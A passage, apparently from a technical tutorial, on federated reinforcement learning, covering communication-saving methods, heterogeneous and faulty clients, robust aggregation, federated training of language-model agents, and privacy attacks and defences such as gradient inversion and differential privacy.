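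The constants also matter. With a step size of 0.5, the settings Salgia and Chi prescribe for this problem give 7 stages of 41 exchanges each, or 287 rounds instead of 10.

They tested both algorithms on a problem of this size, built from the hard case in their proof. With 5 clients and 10 million samples each, Fed-DVR-Q had a smaller error than the other algorithm and sent far fewer bits. When they increased the number of clients from 5 to 25, the samples needed per client fell in proportion, and the communication per client stayed the same.

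These results are for tables of estimates and clients with identical environments. For a neural network, a team will probably have to find a good interval by experiment, starting with frequent exchanges and making them less frequent until performance gets worse.

If the environments differ, long intervals are riskier. Wang, Yang and Su (2024), in *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments*, find that convergence slows as the interval grows, and show that a better analysis could not remove this effect. In their experiments with a fixed step size, the error fell quickly at first, then rose again and levelled off, so a team that checked only the early rounds would miss the rise.

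### Sending summary statistics

A third option is to send totals, as the care units in the sepsis study did. Suppose the server wants to predict a value y from one feature x, using the formula y ≈ wx. Client 1 has two records, with x = 1, y = 1 and x = 2, y = 3. Client 2 has one, with x = 3 and y = 4. The best w is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x²:

| | Sum of xy | Sum of x² | w |
|---|---|---|---|
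| Client 1 | 7 | 5 | 1.40 |
| Client 2 | 12 | 9 | 1.33 |
| Both | 19 | 14 | 1.36 |

The server can compute 1.36, the answer for the pooled records, from just the two sums from each client. Averaging the clients' own answers would give 1.37. The difference is small here, but it can be large when clients have very different amounts or kinds of data.

Liang and colleagues use this idea in Fed-LSVI, a method from September 2026 for clients that learn by trying out policies. They describe each state and action with d features, such as the distance to the dock and the battery charge, and assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. The value of an action is then a weighted sum of its features. To find the weights for one step of the task, each client sends a d × d matrix and a list of d numbers, which correspond to the sums of x² and xy.

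In reinforcement learning, y is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and that estimate changes with every round. So the server starts with the last step of the task. It computes the new weights for that step and sends them to the clients, which use them to compute their totals for the step before. A round for a ten-step task takes ten exchanges between the server and clients. If the clients sent all their totals at once, the earlier steps would rely on outdated values, which would bias the result.

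The clients exchange totals only when they have learned enough to justify it. Each client measures the ratio by which its new experience has increased the determinant of the matrix (with one feature, the determinant is the sum of x²). It multiplies this ratio by the number of episodes since the last exchange and requests another when the product reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer exchanges, but the clients use an outdated policy for longer. Liang and colleagues set the threshold about as high as possible without making the regret bound grow faster.

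With that threshold, communication grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. For 10 clients, five features and five steps, their formula gives a maximum of 458 rounds for 10,000 episodes per client and 624 rounds for a million. If the clients sent their raw trajectories instead, the same increase in episodes would require sending a hundred times as much data.

The method suits problems that a few well-chosen features can describe. The matrix for each step grows with the square of the number of features, from 25 numbers for five features to a million for a thousand. The guarantee weakens as the environments depart from the linear assumption, although Liang and colleagues prove that small departures do little harm.

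### Skipping messages that would change little

Clients that send gradients can also save bandwidth by skipping uploads when their gradients have changed little. Chen and colleagues call their version the lazily aggregated policy gradient. The server stores the last gradient it received from each client. In every round, each client computes a new gradient, compares it with the last one it sent, and uploads the difference only if it is large enough. Otherwise, the server reuses the stored gradient.

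Suppose the server has stored gradients of 0.40 and 0.10 for two clients, and their new gradients are 0.25 and 0.09. If the threshold is 0.05, client 1 uploads its change of −0.15 and client 2 sends nothing. The server's total is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35, while the up-to-date total would be 0.34.

The threshold depends on how far the policy has moved in recent rounds and on how noisy the gradient estimates are. While the policy is moving quickly, a client can skip sending fairly large changes, because the resulting error is small compared with the progress. Later, when the policy moves less, the client skips sending only changes that could be noise.

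Chen and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows at the same rate as when every client uploads every time. The method saves the most uploads when the clients' rewards differ widely in scale, because clients with small rewards barely change the total. In an extreme case with M clients, where one client's problem dominates, it needs only about 1/M as many uploads. In simulations with two and five agents moving to landmarks, it took as many rounds as the ordinary method but considerably fewer uploads. These agents' problems were coupled because they had to avoid colliding, but the method works the same way for uncoupled clients.

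Skipping gradient uploads doesn't reduce downloads, because every client still needs the new policy in each round. It also wastes experience, since the trajectories used to compute a skipped gradient don't contribute to the update. This waste matters most for physical robots.

### Sharing only part of the model

In *Approximated Behavioral Metric-based State Projection for Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, An and Lu, 2025), clients share only the part of the network that turns a state into a short list of numbers, rather than the whole policy. Each client trains this part so that two states get similar numbers if they lead to similar rewards and similar next states. The server averages the clients' versions, and a penalty during local training keeps each client's version close to the average.

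Each client then learns its own policy from these numbers. A delivery robot in a crowded warehouse and one in an empty office could learn together which details of a scene matter but still move at different speeds. The clients no longer share a single policy, so they don't pool what they learn about which actions work best. Guo and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks in which each client had its own version of the environment.

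## Clients that differ, lag or send false updates

A delivery robot may work in an unusual building, run on slow hardware or have a broken sensor. Each problem needs its own remedy, and the remedies can conflict because a server often can't distinguish an unusual client from a faulty one.

### Different environments

Suppose two robots in different buildings each reach a fork with three branches, and the two forks look the same to their sensors. In building 1, the left branch always leads to a charging dock and the right branch never does. In building 2, the reverse is true. The middle branch leads to a dock 60 per cent of the time in both buildings.

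| Branch | Value in building 1 | Value in building 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A server that averages these estimates sends both robots down the middle, where each earns 0.6. No single policy can earn more on average, but each robot could earn 1 by training alone. More data wouldn't help, because the estimates are already correct.

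Jin and colleagues prove in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* that averaging can settle on a suboptimal policy, with a shortfall that depends on how much the clients' transition probabilities differ.

If building 1 had blue walls and building 2 had white ones, a single policy could learn to turn left where the walls are blue. Differences between environments do the most harm when they don't appear in the policy's input.

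### Different behaviour in the same environment

Now suppose the buildings are identical and the fork has two branches. The left branch leads to a dock 30 per cent of the time and the right branch 80 per cent. Robot 1 always goes left and robot 2 always goes right. Robot 1 would never discover the better branch alone, but between them the robots have tried both. *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, by Woo and colleagues, is named for this useful kind of difference between clients.

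To combine the estimates, the server can use Woo and colleagues' weights, which favour the robot with more recent tries of a branch.

The number of tries also helps show which kind of heterogeneity is present. If robot 1 values a branch at 1 and robot 2 values it at 0 after 200 tries each, their buildings almost certainly differ. The same disagreement after only one try each may be due to chance.

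### Personal layers, clusters and fine-tuning

When environments differ, clients can share part of what they learn and keep the rest separate.

**Personal layers.** Guo and colleagues' method has clients share only part of the network. In the first example, the robots could share the layers that recognise a fork and keep separate layers for choosing a branch. Jin and colleagues instead give each environment a short list of numbers, which the shared network takes as an extra input. Like the blue walls, these numbers identify the environment. A robot in a new building has to learn only its own list.

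With **clustering**, the server keeps several policies and averages updates only within groups of similar clients. A client can choose its group by trying each policy and keeping the one that gets the highest reward. Smaller groups pool less experience, so their updates are noisier. Splitting ten equal clients into two groups of five raises the typical error from noise by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent. Clustering is therefore worthwhile only if the groups differ enough to justify the extra noise.

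In **local fine-tuning**, each client starts from the shared policy and continues training alone. Robot 1 would start with estimates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 for the left, middle and right branches. With a step size of 0.1, three tries of the left branch raise its estimate to about 0.64, above the middle branch's 0.6. But the robot has to explore to try the left branch, since the shared policy always takes the middle one.

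A client should also check that the result is better than what it could have learned alone. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of federated training for language-model agents, proposes a test for this. The client tries its current policy and the updated one on held-out tasks, and accepts the update only if the measured gain is more than twice a margin of error. The formula requires a gain in success rate of 30 percentage points with 100 test tasks, 9 points with 1,000 and 3 points with 10,000, assuming a single update and a 5 per cent risk of ending up worse off. Clients with few test tasks will therefore reject many updates that would have helped them.

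### Slow clients and asynchronous updates

In a synchronous round, the server waits for every client. Suppose three robots each take one minute to collect a trajectory and compute a gradient, and a fourth takes four minutes. The server gets four gradients every four minutes. If the server used each gradient on arrival, it would get 13 in the same time, 12 from the fast robots and one from the slow one.

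The slow robot's gradient would then be 12 updates old. Lan presents a method called AFedPG that limits the damage from such delays. When a gradient g arrives, the server does the following:

1. It mixes g with the direction of the previous update: d ← (1 − α)d + αg, where α depends on how late the gradient is.
2. It moves the policy a fixed distance in that direction, however large d is. A late gradient therefore can't cause an unusually large change.
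3. It sends the client a policy slightly ahead of the new one, and the client starts collecting again.

The third step corrects for the old gradients in the mixture. Suppose the latest update moved a parameter from 1.0 to 1.2, and α is 0.5. The server sends the client 1.4. If the gradient changes steadily over this range, the average of the old gradient at 1.0 and the new one at 1.4 equals the gradient at 1.2, which is the one the server wants. The general formula is

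θ_sent = θ_new + ((1 − α)/α)(θ_new − θ_old)

With α = 0.2, the server would send 2.0. This is worth watching with physical robots, because they would be running a policy well beyond the one the server has reached.

Lan proves that with AFedPG, the number of trajectories each client needs falls in proportion to the number of clients. He tested it on four simulated walking and swimming tasks, with the slowest client taking about four times as long as the fastest. With four and eight clients, AFedPG processed the same number of trajectories in much less time than the synchronous version. It also earned much higher rewards than A3C. It performed poorly without the look-ahead step.

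Asynchronous training gives fast clients more influence. In the example, the slow robot supplies 1 of 13 updates instead of 1 of 4. That does little harm if all the buildings are alike, as they are in Lan's tests, but if the buildings differ, the policy will favour the fast robots' buildings.

Lan notes that AFedPG doesn't protect against malicious clients. They would be hard to detect because the server receives gradients one at a time, from different versions of the policy. A synchronous server can compare gradients from the same version.

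### FedPG-BR: filtering out false gradients

A client with failing hardware might send random numbers, and a malicious one might send the update that does the most harm. Researchers call both kinds of client "Byzantine", after a thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors.

Even a few clients that send false updates can reverse the average gradient. If three of ten clients reverse their gradients and multiply them by 2.5, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 2.5 = −0.05 times the true gradient, so the policy slowly gets worse.

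Fan and colleagues designed FedPG-BR to prevent this as long as fewer than half the clients are faulty. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends its current policy to all K clients.
2. Each client collects B trajectories with that policy and sends back the average gradient.
3. The server filters the gradients and averages those that remain.
4. The server makes a series of small updates, using a few new trajectories of its own for each.

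The filter in step 3 relies on honest gradients being close together. It assumes that the gradient from any single trajectory is within a distance σ of the true gradient. The server can estimate σ itself. It then does the following:

1. Set a distance limit of 2σ√(V/B), where V = 2 log(2K/δ) and δ is a small allowed probability of failure.
2. Find the candidates, which are the gradients that have more than half of all the gradients (including themselves) within the limit.
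3. Average the candidates and pick the one closest to that average as the reference.
4. Keep every gradient within the limit of the reference.
5. If this leaves fewer gradients than the assumed number of honest clients, start again with the looser limit of 2σ.

Suppose a policy has one parameter and the distance limit is 0.1. Seven honest clients send gradients of 0.40, 0.42, 0.43, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 0.48, and three attackers send −1.00, −1.10 and −1.20. Each honest gradient has seven gradients within the limit, counting itself, while no false one has more than three. The candidates average 0.44, so the gradient of 0.44 becomes the reference. The filter then keeps only the seven honest gradients, and their average is 0.44. Without the filter, the average would have been −0.02.

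Larger batches make the filter stricter because the honest clients' averages move closer together. With ten clients and the largest δ that Fan and colleagues' theorem allows, the first limit is about 0.96σ for batches of 100 trajectories and 0.33σ for batches of 1,000. A false gradient close enough to the honest ones can still pass, but Fan and colleagues show that it can then be at most 3σ from the true gradient.

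In step 4, the server reduces noise in much the same way as Salgia and Chi's reference table. It uses each new trajectory to estimate the gradient at its current policy and at the old policy it sent out, then adds the change from old to current to the clients' average. If the clients' average is 0.44, and a small batch gives estimates of 0.35 at the old policy and 0.30 at the current one, the server uses 0.44 − 0.05 = 0.39. The new trajectories come from the current policy, so an importance weight corrects the estimate at the old one.

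This requires the server to have its own copy of the environment and to collect about as many trajectories there per round as one client does. A robot manufacturer could arrange that, but a server for hospitals would need its own patients or an accurate simulator, and a simulator that accurate would make federation less necessary.

### What more clients gain, and what faulty ones cost

Fan and colleagues measure progress by the expected squared size of the gradient, which is near zero once small changes no longer improve the policy. To bring it down to ε, the number of trajectories each client needs is of the order of

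(1/K^(2/3) + f^(4/3)) / ε^(5/3)

where f is the share of clients that are faulty. For a single client, this is 1/ε^(5/3), compared with 1/ε² for the basic policy gradient. At ε = 0.001, that is ten times fewer trajectories, leaving out constants.

If every client is honest, the gains from adding clients are as follows:

| Clients | Trajectories per client, relative to one client alone | Total trajectories, relative to one client alone |
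|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.22 (4.6 times fewer) | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.046 (22 times fewer) | 4.6 |

The totals leave out the trajectories that the server collects. Each client needs less experience if it joins, but the group as a whole uses more, so this isn't a linear speed-up. That is a good trade when each robot has an hour to spare, but it may not be when one company owns all ten robots and pays for every hour.

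With three faulty clients in ten, f^(4/3) is 0.20, nearly as large as the 0.22 from the first term. By this formula, each client would still need 2.4 times fewer trajectories than it would alone. But the formula leaves out constants, and in the full theorem the constant for faulty clients is much larger. With even one faulty client in ten, the theorem's error term from noise and false gradients is more than twice that of a single honest client using the same batch size. The theorem puts a limit on the damage from false gradients, but it doesn't prove that such a group does better than one client alone; the evidence for that comes from experiments.

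### Tests with three faulty clients in ten

Fan and colleagues tested FedPG-BR on balancing a pole, landing a simulated spacecraft and making a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah run. With no faulty clients, three clients learned clearly faster than one, and ten learned faster still.

They then made three of the ten clients faulty in one of three ways:

- **Random noise:** the client sends a random vector.
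- **Random actions:** the client ignores the policy and acts at random, as a broken robot might, but computes its gradient as if it had followed the policy.
- **Reversed gradients:** the client multiplies its correct gradient by −2.5.

On HalfCheetah, two federated methods without the filter did worse with ten clients, three of them faulty, than with one honest client. When the faulty clients took random actions, neither method learned at all. FedPG-BR did about as well under all three kinds of fault as it had with ten honest clients.

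A harder test used three attackers who knew how the filter worked. They combined their own gradients to estimate the true gradient and σ, then all sent the same kind of false update, a vector shifted by about 3σ, which was as far as they could shift it without being obvious. FedPG-BR did only slightly worse than with ten honest clients, and still much better than one client alone. The paper averages each result over ten runs and gives charts but no exact figures. The comparisons show that filtering helps, but not that this filter is better than a simpler one, such as taking the median of each parameter.

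The method assumes that all clients have the same environment, as they did in these tests. If eight buildings were alike and two were different, honest robots in those two would send unusual gradients, and the filter might discard them every time. The shared policy would then learn nothing about those buildings. Clustering the clients first could help, but each cluster would need its own honest majority.

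### Robust federated Q-learning

In *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, Maity and Mitra (2026) develop a method for clients that learn tables of action values. They assume that all clients have the same environment but may behave differently in it.

Each client averages many steps into one accurate estimate of the next Q-table, as in Salgia and Chi's Fed-DVR-Q, instead of making many small updates alone. The server then combines the estimates with a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values.

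Suppose seven honest clients estimate an entry at 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and three attackers all send 5. In a simple version of trimming, the server drops the three highest and three lowest values and averages the other four, which gives 0.515. The honest average is 0.504, so the attackers moved the result by only 0.011. They could move it less if the honest estimates were closer together, which is why the clients gather many steps before they report.

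Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the largest error in the table is at most

(1/√(λT)) × (1/√N + f)

where N is the number of clients, T is the number of steps each one gathers, f is again the share of faulty clients, and λ is how often a client visits the state and action it visits least. Relative to a single honest client, the second factor is:

| Clients | None faulty | 30 per cent faulty |
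|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

With no faulty clients, this is a linear speed-up, which FedPG-BR's bound doesn't reach. If 30 per cent of clients are faulty, adding clients cannot bring the factor below 0.3. More experience per client still helps, because both parts of the error shrink as T grows. Maity and Mitra also prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of about f/√T, so their method is close to the best possible. The number of exchanges grows only with the logarithms of N and T.

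The method also extends to clients that each see only part of the environment. Differences in behaviour between clients are less useful when some may send false updates. If only robot 2 has tried the right branch, the server can't check its report against anyone else's. To outvote three faulty clients, at least seven clients need to know about each branch. Clients can therefore spread out if they are trusted, but their experience needs to overlap if false updates are a concern.

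These guarantees are for tables. For neural networks, the tests of FedPG-BR are more relevant.

### FedAgent: a hundred simulated users

Researchers have recently applied federated training to language models that act as agents. *Federated Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called FedAgent in two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, the model does household tasks described in text, such as heating something and putting it away. In WebShop, it has to find and buy a suitable item in a shop with 1.1 million products.

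They divided each set of tasks among 100 simulated clients with 100 tasks each. In every round, the server picked two clients at random. Each trained the whole model on its own tasks with GRPO, and the server averaged the results. The baselines were a model trained centrally on all the tasks and models trained on the tasks of one client. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Model | ALFWorld, one client | ALFWorld, central | ALFWorld, FedAgent | WebShop, one client | WebShop, central | WebShop, FedAgent |
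|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30–45 | 51.6 | 64.1 | 48–57 | 57.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28–31 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 55–59 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36–42 | 73.3 | 75.5 | 34–49 | 64.7 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30–38 | 54.9 | 61.2 | 51–56 | 56.2 | 57.8 |

The single-client ranges cover three of the 100 clients. FedAgent beat all three, and matched or beat central training in most cases, although many of its differences from central training are within the variation between runs.

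Surprisingly, federated training beat central training, perhaps because it included twice as many attempted tasks. FedAgent ran for 70 rounds, with two clients each training for three passes of 64 tasks per round, or 26,880 attempted tasks in total. The central model trained for 210 passes of 64 tasks, or 13,440. A fairer comparison would give both the same number of attempted tasks.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues also varied how the clients differed, using the smallest model:

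- **Preference:** clients have different types of task, such as shopping for electronics or for clothes.
- **Coverage:** some clients have many different tasks and others only a few.
- **Hardness:** some clients have mostly tasks that an already trained model can solve, and others have mostly tasks it can't.

Even in the most extreme settings, success rates generally reached 50 to 60 per cent. But all three kinds change which tasks a client has, not how the environment responds. The task description also indicates what to do, as the blue walls did in the robot example, so one policy can handle both electronics and clothes. According to Yang and colleagues, another 2026 preprint by the same team found that such models tolerate differences in tasks but not in how the environment works. A team whose clients use different software should test that case before relying on FedAgent's results.

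### Fed-SE: five different environments

*Fed-SE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives each of five clients a different environment: WebShop, a maze, the word game Wordle, a crafting game and a grid world in which the model follows instructions. All clients use the same 7-billion-parameter model and train only a small adapter. In each round, a client attempts tasks, keeps the successful trajectories and trains its adapter to imitate all those it has collected so far. The server then averages the adapters with equal weights. An adapter takes 76 MB, while the full model would take about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter.

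| Success rate | Grid world | WebShop | Crafting | Maze | Wordle | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Central training | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Federated averaging | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Fed-SE | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

The last column is an unweighted mean across the tasks. The paper gives averages of 0.53, 0.49, 0.56 and 0.66 without explaining how it weights the tasks. Its headline improvement of 18 per cent over federated averaging comes from those figures. The maze accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gain in the unweighted mean.

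The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of federation, because Fed-SE's clients learn from their own new attempts, while all three baselines learn only from a fixed set of demonstrations. A client that practised alone might have improved just as much. The clearest evidence about federation comes from comparing local training with federated averaging, since both use the same demonstrations. Federated averaging did better than local training in four environments and worse in WebShop.

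Fed-SE's equal weights matter because the clients differ. When Chen, Shi and colleagues weighted each client by its number of successes, the average fell from 66.1 to 59.8 per cent, by the paper's own measure, because easy environments produce more successes and so had too much influence. Removing the filter that discards failed attempts reduced the average to 40.5 per cent.

Both studies divided public benchmarks among simulated clients rather than using private data. Fed-SE has no formal privacy protection, and the paper warns that someone might be able to reconstruct training data from the adapters.

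A filter like FedPG-BR's would also be a poor fit for both FedAgent and Fed-SE. FedAgent averages two clients per round, so if they disagree, the server can't use a majority to tell which one is faulty. If 30 of the 100 clients were faulty, about half the rounds would include at least one of them. On ALFWorld, two clients per round worked better than one or four, so adding enough clients for a majority vote might reduce performance. Fed-SE has five clients, but each has a different environment, so even updates from honest clients may differ widely.

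## How much privacy shared updates give

A hospital in a federation doesn't share its trajectories, but it computes every update from them, so someone who receives an update can sometimes recover information about the patients. Cheruiyot and colleagues write that agents can share parameters or gradients "without compromising sensitive information". *Federated Learning Privacy* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks and defences, finds that this assumption fails in a wide variety of settings.

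### Recovering a record from one gradient

Suppose a hospital trains a one-layer model to predict a number y from a patient's measurements x. The prediction is w·x + b, the error e is the prediction minus y, and the loss is ½e². The gradients are

∇w = e × x and ∇b = e

The gradient for the weights is the patient's record multiplied by the error, and the gradient for b is the error itself. The first row of the sepsis record had a temperature of 39.1, a blood pressure of 84 and a lactate level of 4.6. If the error is −0.5, the hospital sends (−19.55, −42, −2.3) and −0.5. Dividing the first three numbers by the last gives back the patient's exact measurements.

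A policy gradient can also reveal the action. Suppose a policy chooses low, medium and high doses with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and it picks the high dose. The gradient at the policy's output is the advantage multiplied by (−0.2, −0.5, 0.7). The chosen dose has the largest entry in absolute value, whether the advantage is positive or negative. In *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bhujel, Shi and colleagues prove that an attacker can recover the action from this pattern in common kinds of network. The proof requires that no action has a probability of 1 and that any bonus for randomness is small.

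Averaging over patients makes recovery harder. With two patients, the hospital in the example still sends four numbers, but they now depend on eight unknowns (three measurements and an error for each patient), so many pairs of patients would fit. But a large network gives the attacker far more numbers, and the attacker may also know what real data looks like. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes attacks that search only among images that a generator trained on public data can produce, which leaves far fewer candidates.

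### Reconstructing steps that fit the environment

Researchers call this kind of attack gradient inversion. He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, test it on three clients that train a shared value network. The attacker intercepts a client's gradient, has an identical copy of the network, and knows 0.3 per cent of the training data, perhaps from a public dataset. The attack works as follows:

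1. Start with a random step (s, a, r, s′).
2. Compute the gradient that this step would produce.
3. Adjust the step to bring its gradient closer to the real one, with penalties for implausible values.
4. Repeat until the gradients nearly match.

The penalties are needed because different steps can produce the same gradient. In Q-learning, the reward and the next state affect the gradient only through the target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). In the corridor, a step from cell 2 to cell 3 earns 0 and leads to a state worth 1, so its target is 0.9. An imaginary step that ended the run with a reward of 0.9 would have the same target and so the same gradient. An attacker who knows how the corridor works can rule out the imaginary step, because the corridor has no reward of 0.9 and a step towards the dock from cell 2 leads to cell 3.

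He and Anle's attack therefore penalises unusual states, rewards outside the possible range, and next states that differ from the predictions of a model of the environment. The attacker trains that model on the 0.3 per cent of known data.

They tested the attack on Atari games, a car-racing game, four simulated robots and a small grid world. With the best settings, it recovered 93 per cent of the actions in Pong and 89 per cent in Qbert. Its reconstructed images scored 0.96 and 0.98 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the penalty on unusual states, it still recovered 85 and 81 per cent of the actions.

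The attack became much less accurate when each gradient was an average over several steps. These are the mean squared errors in the reconstructed states:

| Steps per gradient | Pong | Hopper (a one-legged robot) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000008 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.00004 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.00008 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.0003 |

In Pong, the attack often recovered only unusable noise from batches of more than three steps. It worked better on Hopper, whose states are short lists of numbers, like sepsis records, rather than images. Most federated clients average over far more than ten steps, though, so these results mainly show a risk with small batches.

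### Local steps and the order of updates

A client that makes several local updates sends only the total change, which mixes gradients computed at different parameters. This usually makes inversion harder, but the protection depends on the client using different data for each update. In the one-layer model, a hospital that trained 20 times on the same patient would send a sum of 20 multiples of that patient's record, and the same division would recover the record. Many passes over a small dataset can also make a network memorise individual records.

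Sending a separate gradient for every step is much riskier, because consecutive steps resemble each other. Bhujel and colleagues attacked a simulated robot that was learning to find its way around a home. Their attacker trained a network on other trajectories from the same kind of task, then used it to turn the robot's gradients into camera images. The typical error was 23 per cent of the brightness range when the network used one gradient at a time, and 12 per cent when it used eight in order. The attack recovered every action in both cases and took less than 5 milliseconds per image. An older method that treated each gradient separately took 39 seconds per image and recovered under a third of the actions.

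Bhujel and colleagues expect updates that combine several local steps to leak less of this structure.

### What a finished policy gives away

A policy can reveal private information even when the updates are protected. If a delivery robot always takes the long way round one room, something probably blocks the short way. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019) reconstructed the map of a grid world from a policy trained in it. In another test, an attacker with a list of candidate environments identified the one the policy was trained in.

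An attacker may also want to know whether a particular person's trajectory was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If the policy was trained only on data from sepsis patients, membership would reveal that the person had sepsis. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies an attacker who sees only the trajectories that the trained policy produces, so the attack doesn't need access to gradients.

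### Secure aggregation and trusted hardware

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any of them. In one common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have updates of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.25, and the secret numbers are 7 for clients 1 and 2, −3 for clients 1 and 3, and 5 for clients 2 and 3:

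- Client 1 sends 0.40 + 7 − 3 = 4.40.
- Client 2 sends 0.10 − 7 + 5 = −1.90.
- Client 3 sends 0.25 + 3 − 5 = −1.75.

The total is 0.75, the same as for the original updates. Real systems use very large random numbers and include extra steps to handle clients that drop out.

The total can still reveal a client's update. If only two clients take part, either can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. FedAgent averages two clients per round, so secure aggregation would hide each client's update from the server but not from the other client.

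Trusted hardware protects data while a program is using it. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called an enclave, that the machine's owner can't read. Before sending an update, a client can check a signed statement from the processor about which program is running. The server then combines the updates inside the enclave and releases only the result. Clients have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring timing and memory use.

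Secure aggregation and encryption in transit do not limit what the finished policy reveals. *HIV-PrivFed*, a study of federated HIV risk prediction, distinguishes both from differential privacy and notes that only differential privacy gives a guarantee for individual records.

Methods that save bandwidth can't be relied on to protect privacy. When Bhujel and colleagues kept only the largest 10 per cent of the gradient entries, their attack still recovered 99.9 per cent of the actions from a robot trained with PPO. Rounding to 8 bits made no difference either. Rounding to 4 bits cut recovery to 38 per cent, but they hadn't retrained the attacker on rounded gradients, and doing so might raise that figure.

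### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the result. Let M be a training method that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

With δ = 0 and ε = 1, no result can be more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely with a patient's data as without it. A small δ, such as 0.00001, allows for rare exceptions. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a patient's data was used. If δ = 0, seeing the result can raise that to at most:

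| ε | Likelihood ratio, at most | Attacker's belief, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do less well. The guarantee applies whatever else the attacker knows, and no later use of the result can weaken it. But it doesn't hide facts about the whole group, so a private policy can still learn to avoid high doses if they harm most patients.

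### Clipping and noise

In *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*, Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025) make policy gradients private by first clipping each person's update, shrinking it to length S if it is longer. They then average K updates and add random noise with standard deviation zS/K to every parameter, where z sets the strength of the protection.

The same calculation works for clients. Suppose ten clients train a policy with one parameter, and S and z are both 1. Nine each send 0.4 and one sends 3, which clipping reduces to 1. The average is (9 × 0.4 + 1)/10 = 0.46. Removing any client changes the total by at most 1, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the total, or 0.1 to the average, hides whether that client took part. At δ = 0.00001, this gives an ε of about 4.4 for one round.

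With more clients, the noise in the average shrinks. It shrinks more slowly if clients don't trust the server and each adds enough noise to protect itself:

| Clients | Noise in the average, added once by the server | Noise in the average, added by every client |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The two columns differ by a factor of √K, where K is the number of sites. *Federated Transfer Learning with Differential Privacy* (2024) proves a gap of the same size for linear regression.

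Secure aggregation can close this gap. Each client adds only a small share of the noise, with a standard deviation of zS/√K, and the shares add up to the amount the server would have added. The server never sees these lightly noised updates individually. The method relies on enough clients adding their share.

Every round uses up some of the privacy budget. If every client takes part in 100 rounds, z has to rise from 1 to 10 to keep the total ε at 4.4. With ten clients, the noise in the average is then 1, which equals the largest update that clipping allows. With 1,000 clients, the noise is 0.01. Client-level differential privacy is therefore much more practical for thousands of phones than for ten hospitals.

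Policies with many parameters are also harder to protect, because each parameter gets its own noise. For a network with 1.6 million parameters, the norm of the noise vector is about 1,265 times the typical size of the noise in one parameter.

### A step, a trajectory, a patient or a client

The guarantee depends on what counts as one person's data in the definition. For the sepsis policy, there are four possibilities:

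- **A step** is one set of measurements and the dose that followed.
- **A trajectory** is one hospital stay.
- **A patient** may have had several stays.
- **A client** is the whole hospital.

A privacy guarantee for a small unit of data gives much weaker protection to a larger one. If δ = 0 and ε = 1 for each step, then ε = 5 for a five-step trajectory covering one hospital stay, and ε = 15 for a patient with three such stays. With ε = 15, changing the patient's data can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e¹⁵, which is over three million, so a guarantee described as "ε = 1" could provide the patient with almost no protection.

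When the clients are phones, protecting a client usually means protecting one person. For hospitals, protecting each patient is normally enough, and it takes less noise than protecting the whole hospital because a hospital has many patients. Protecting the whole hospital makes sense if the hospital also wants to hide how it treats people.

Rio and colleagues protect trajectories and assume each user contributes one. Their method is on-policy and uses each trajectory for only one update, so the privacy budget doesn't accumulate from round to round. A method with a replay buffer would use the same trajectory many times and need more careful privacy accounting. A federation would also need it if patients return or the same clients have to be protected in every round.

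### What the protection costs

He and Anle added noise to their clients' gradients and measured both the policy's reward and the attack's success. These are the results for Hopper:

| Variance of the noise | Reward | Actions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 95.5 | 81% |
| 0.0001 | 90.5 | 78% |
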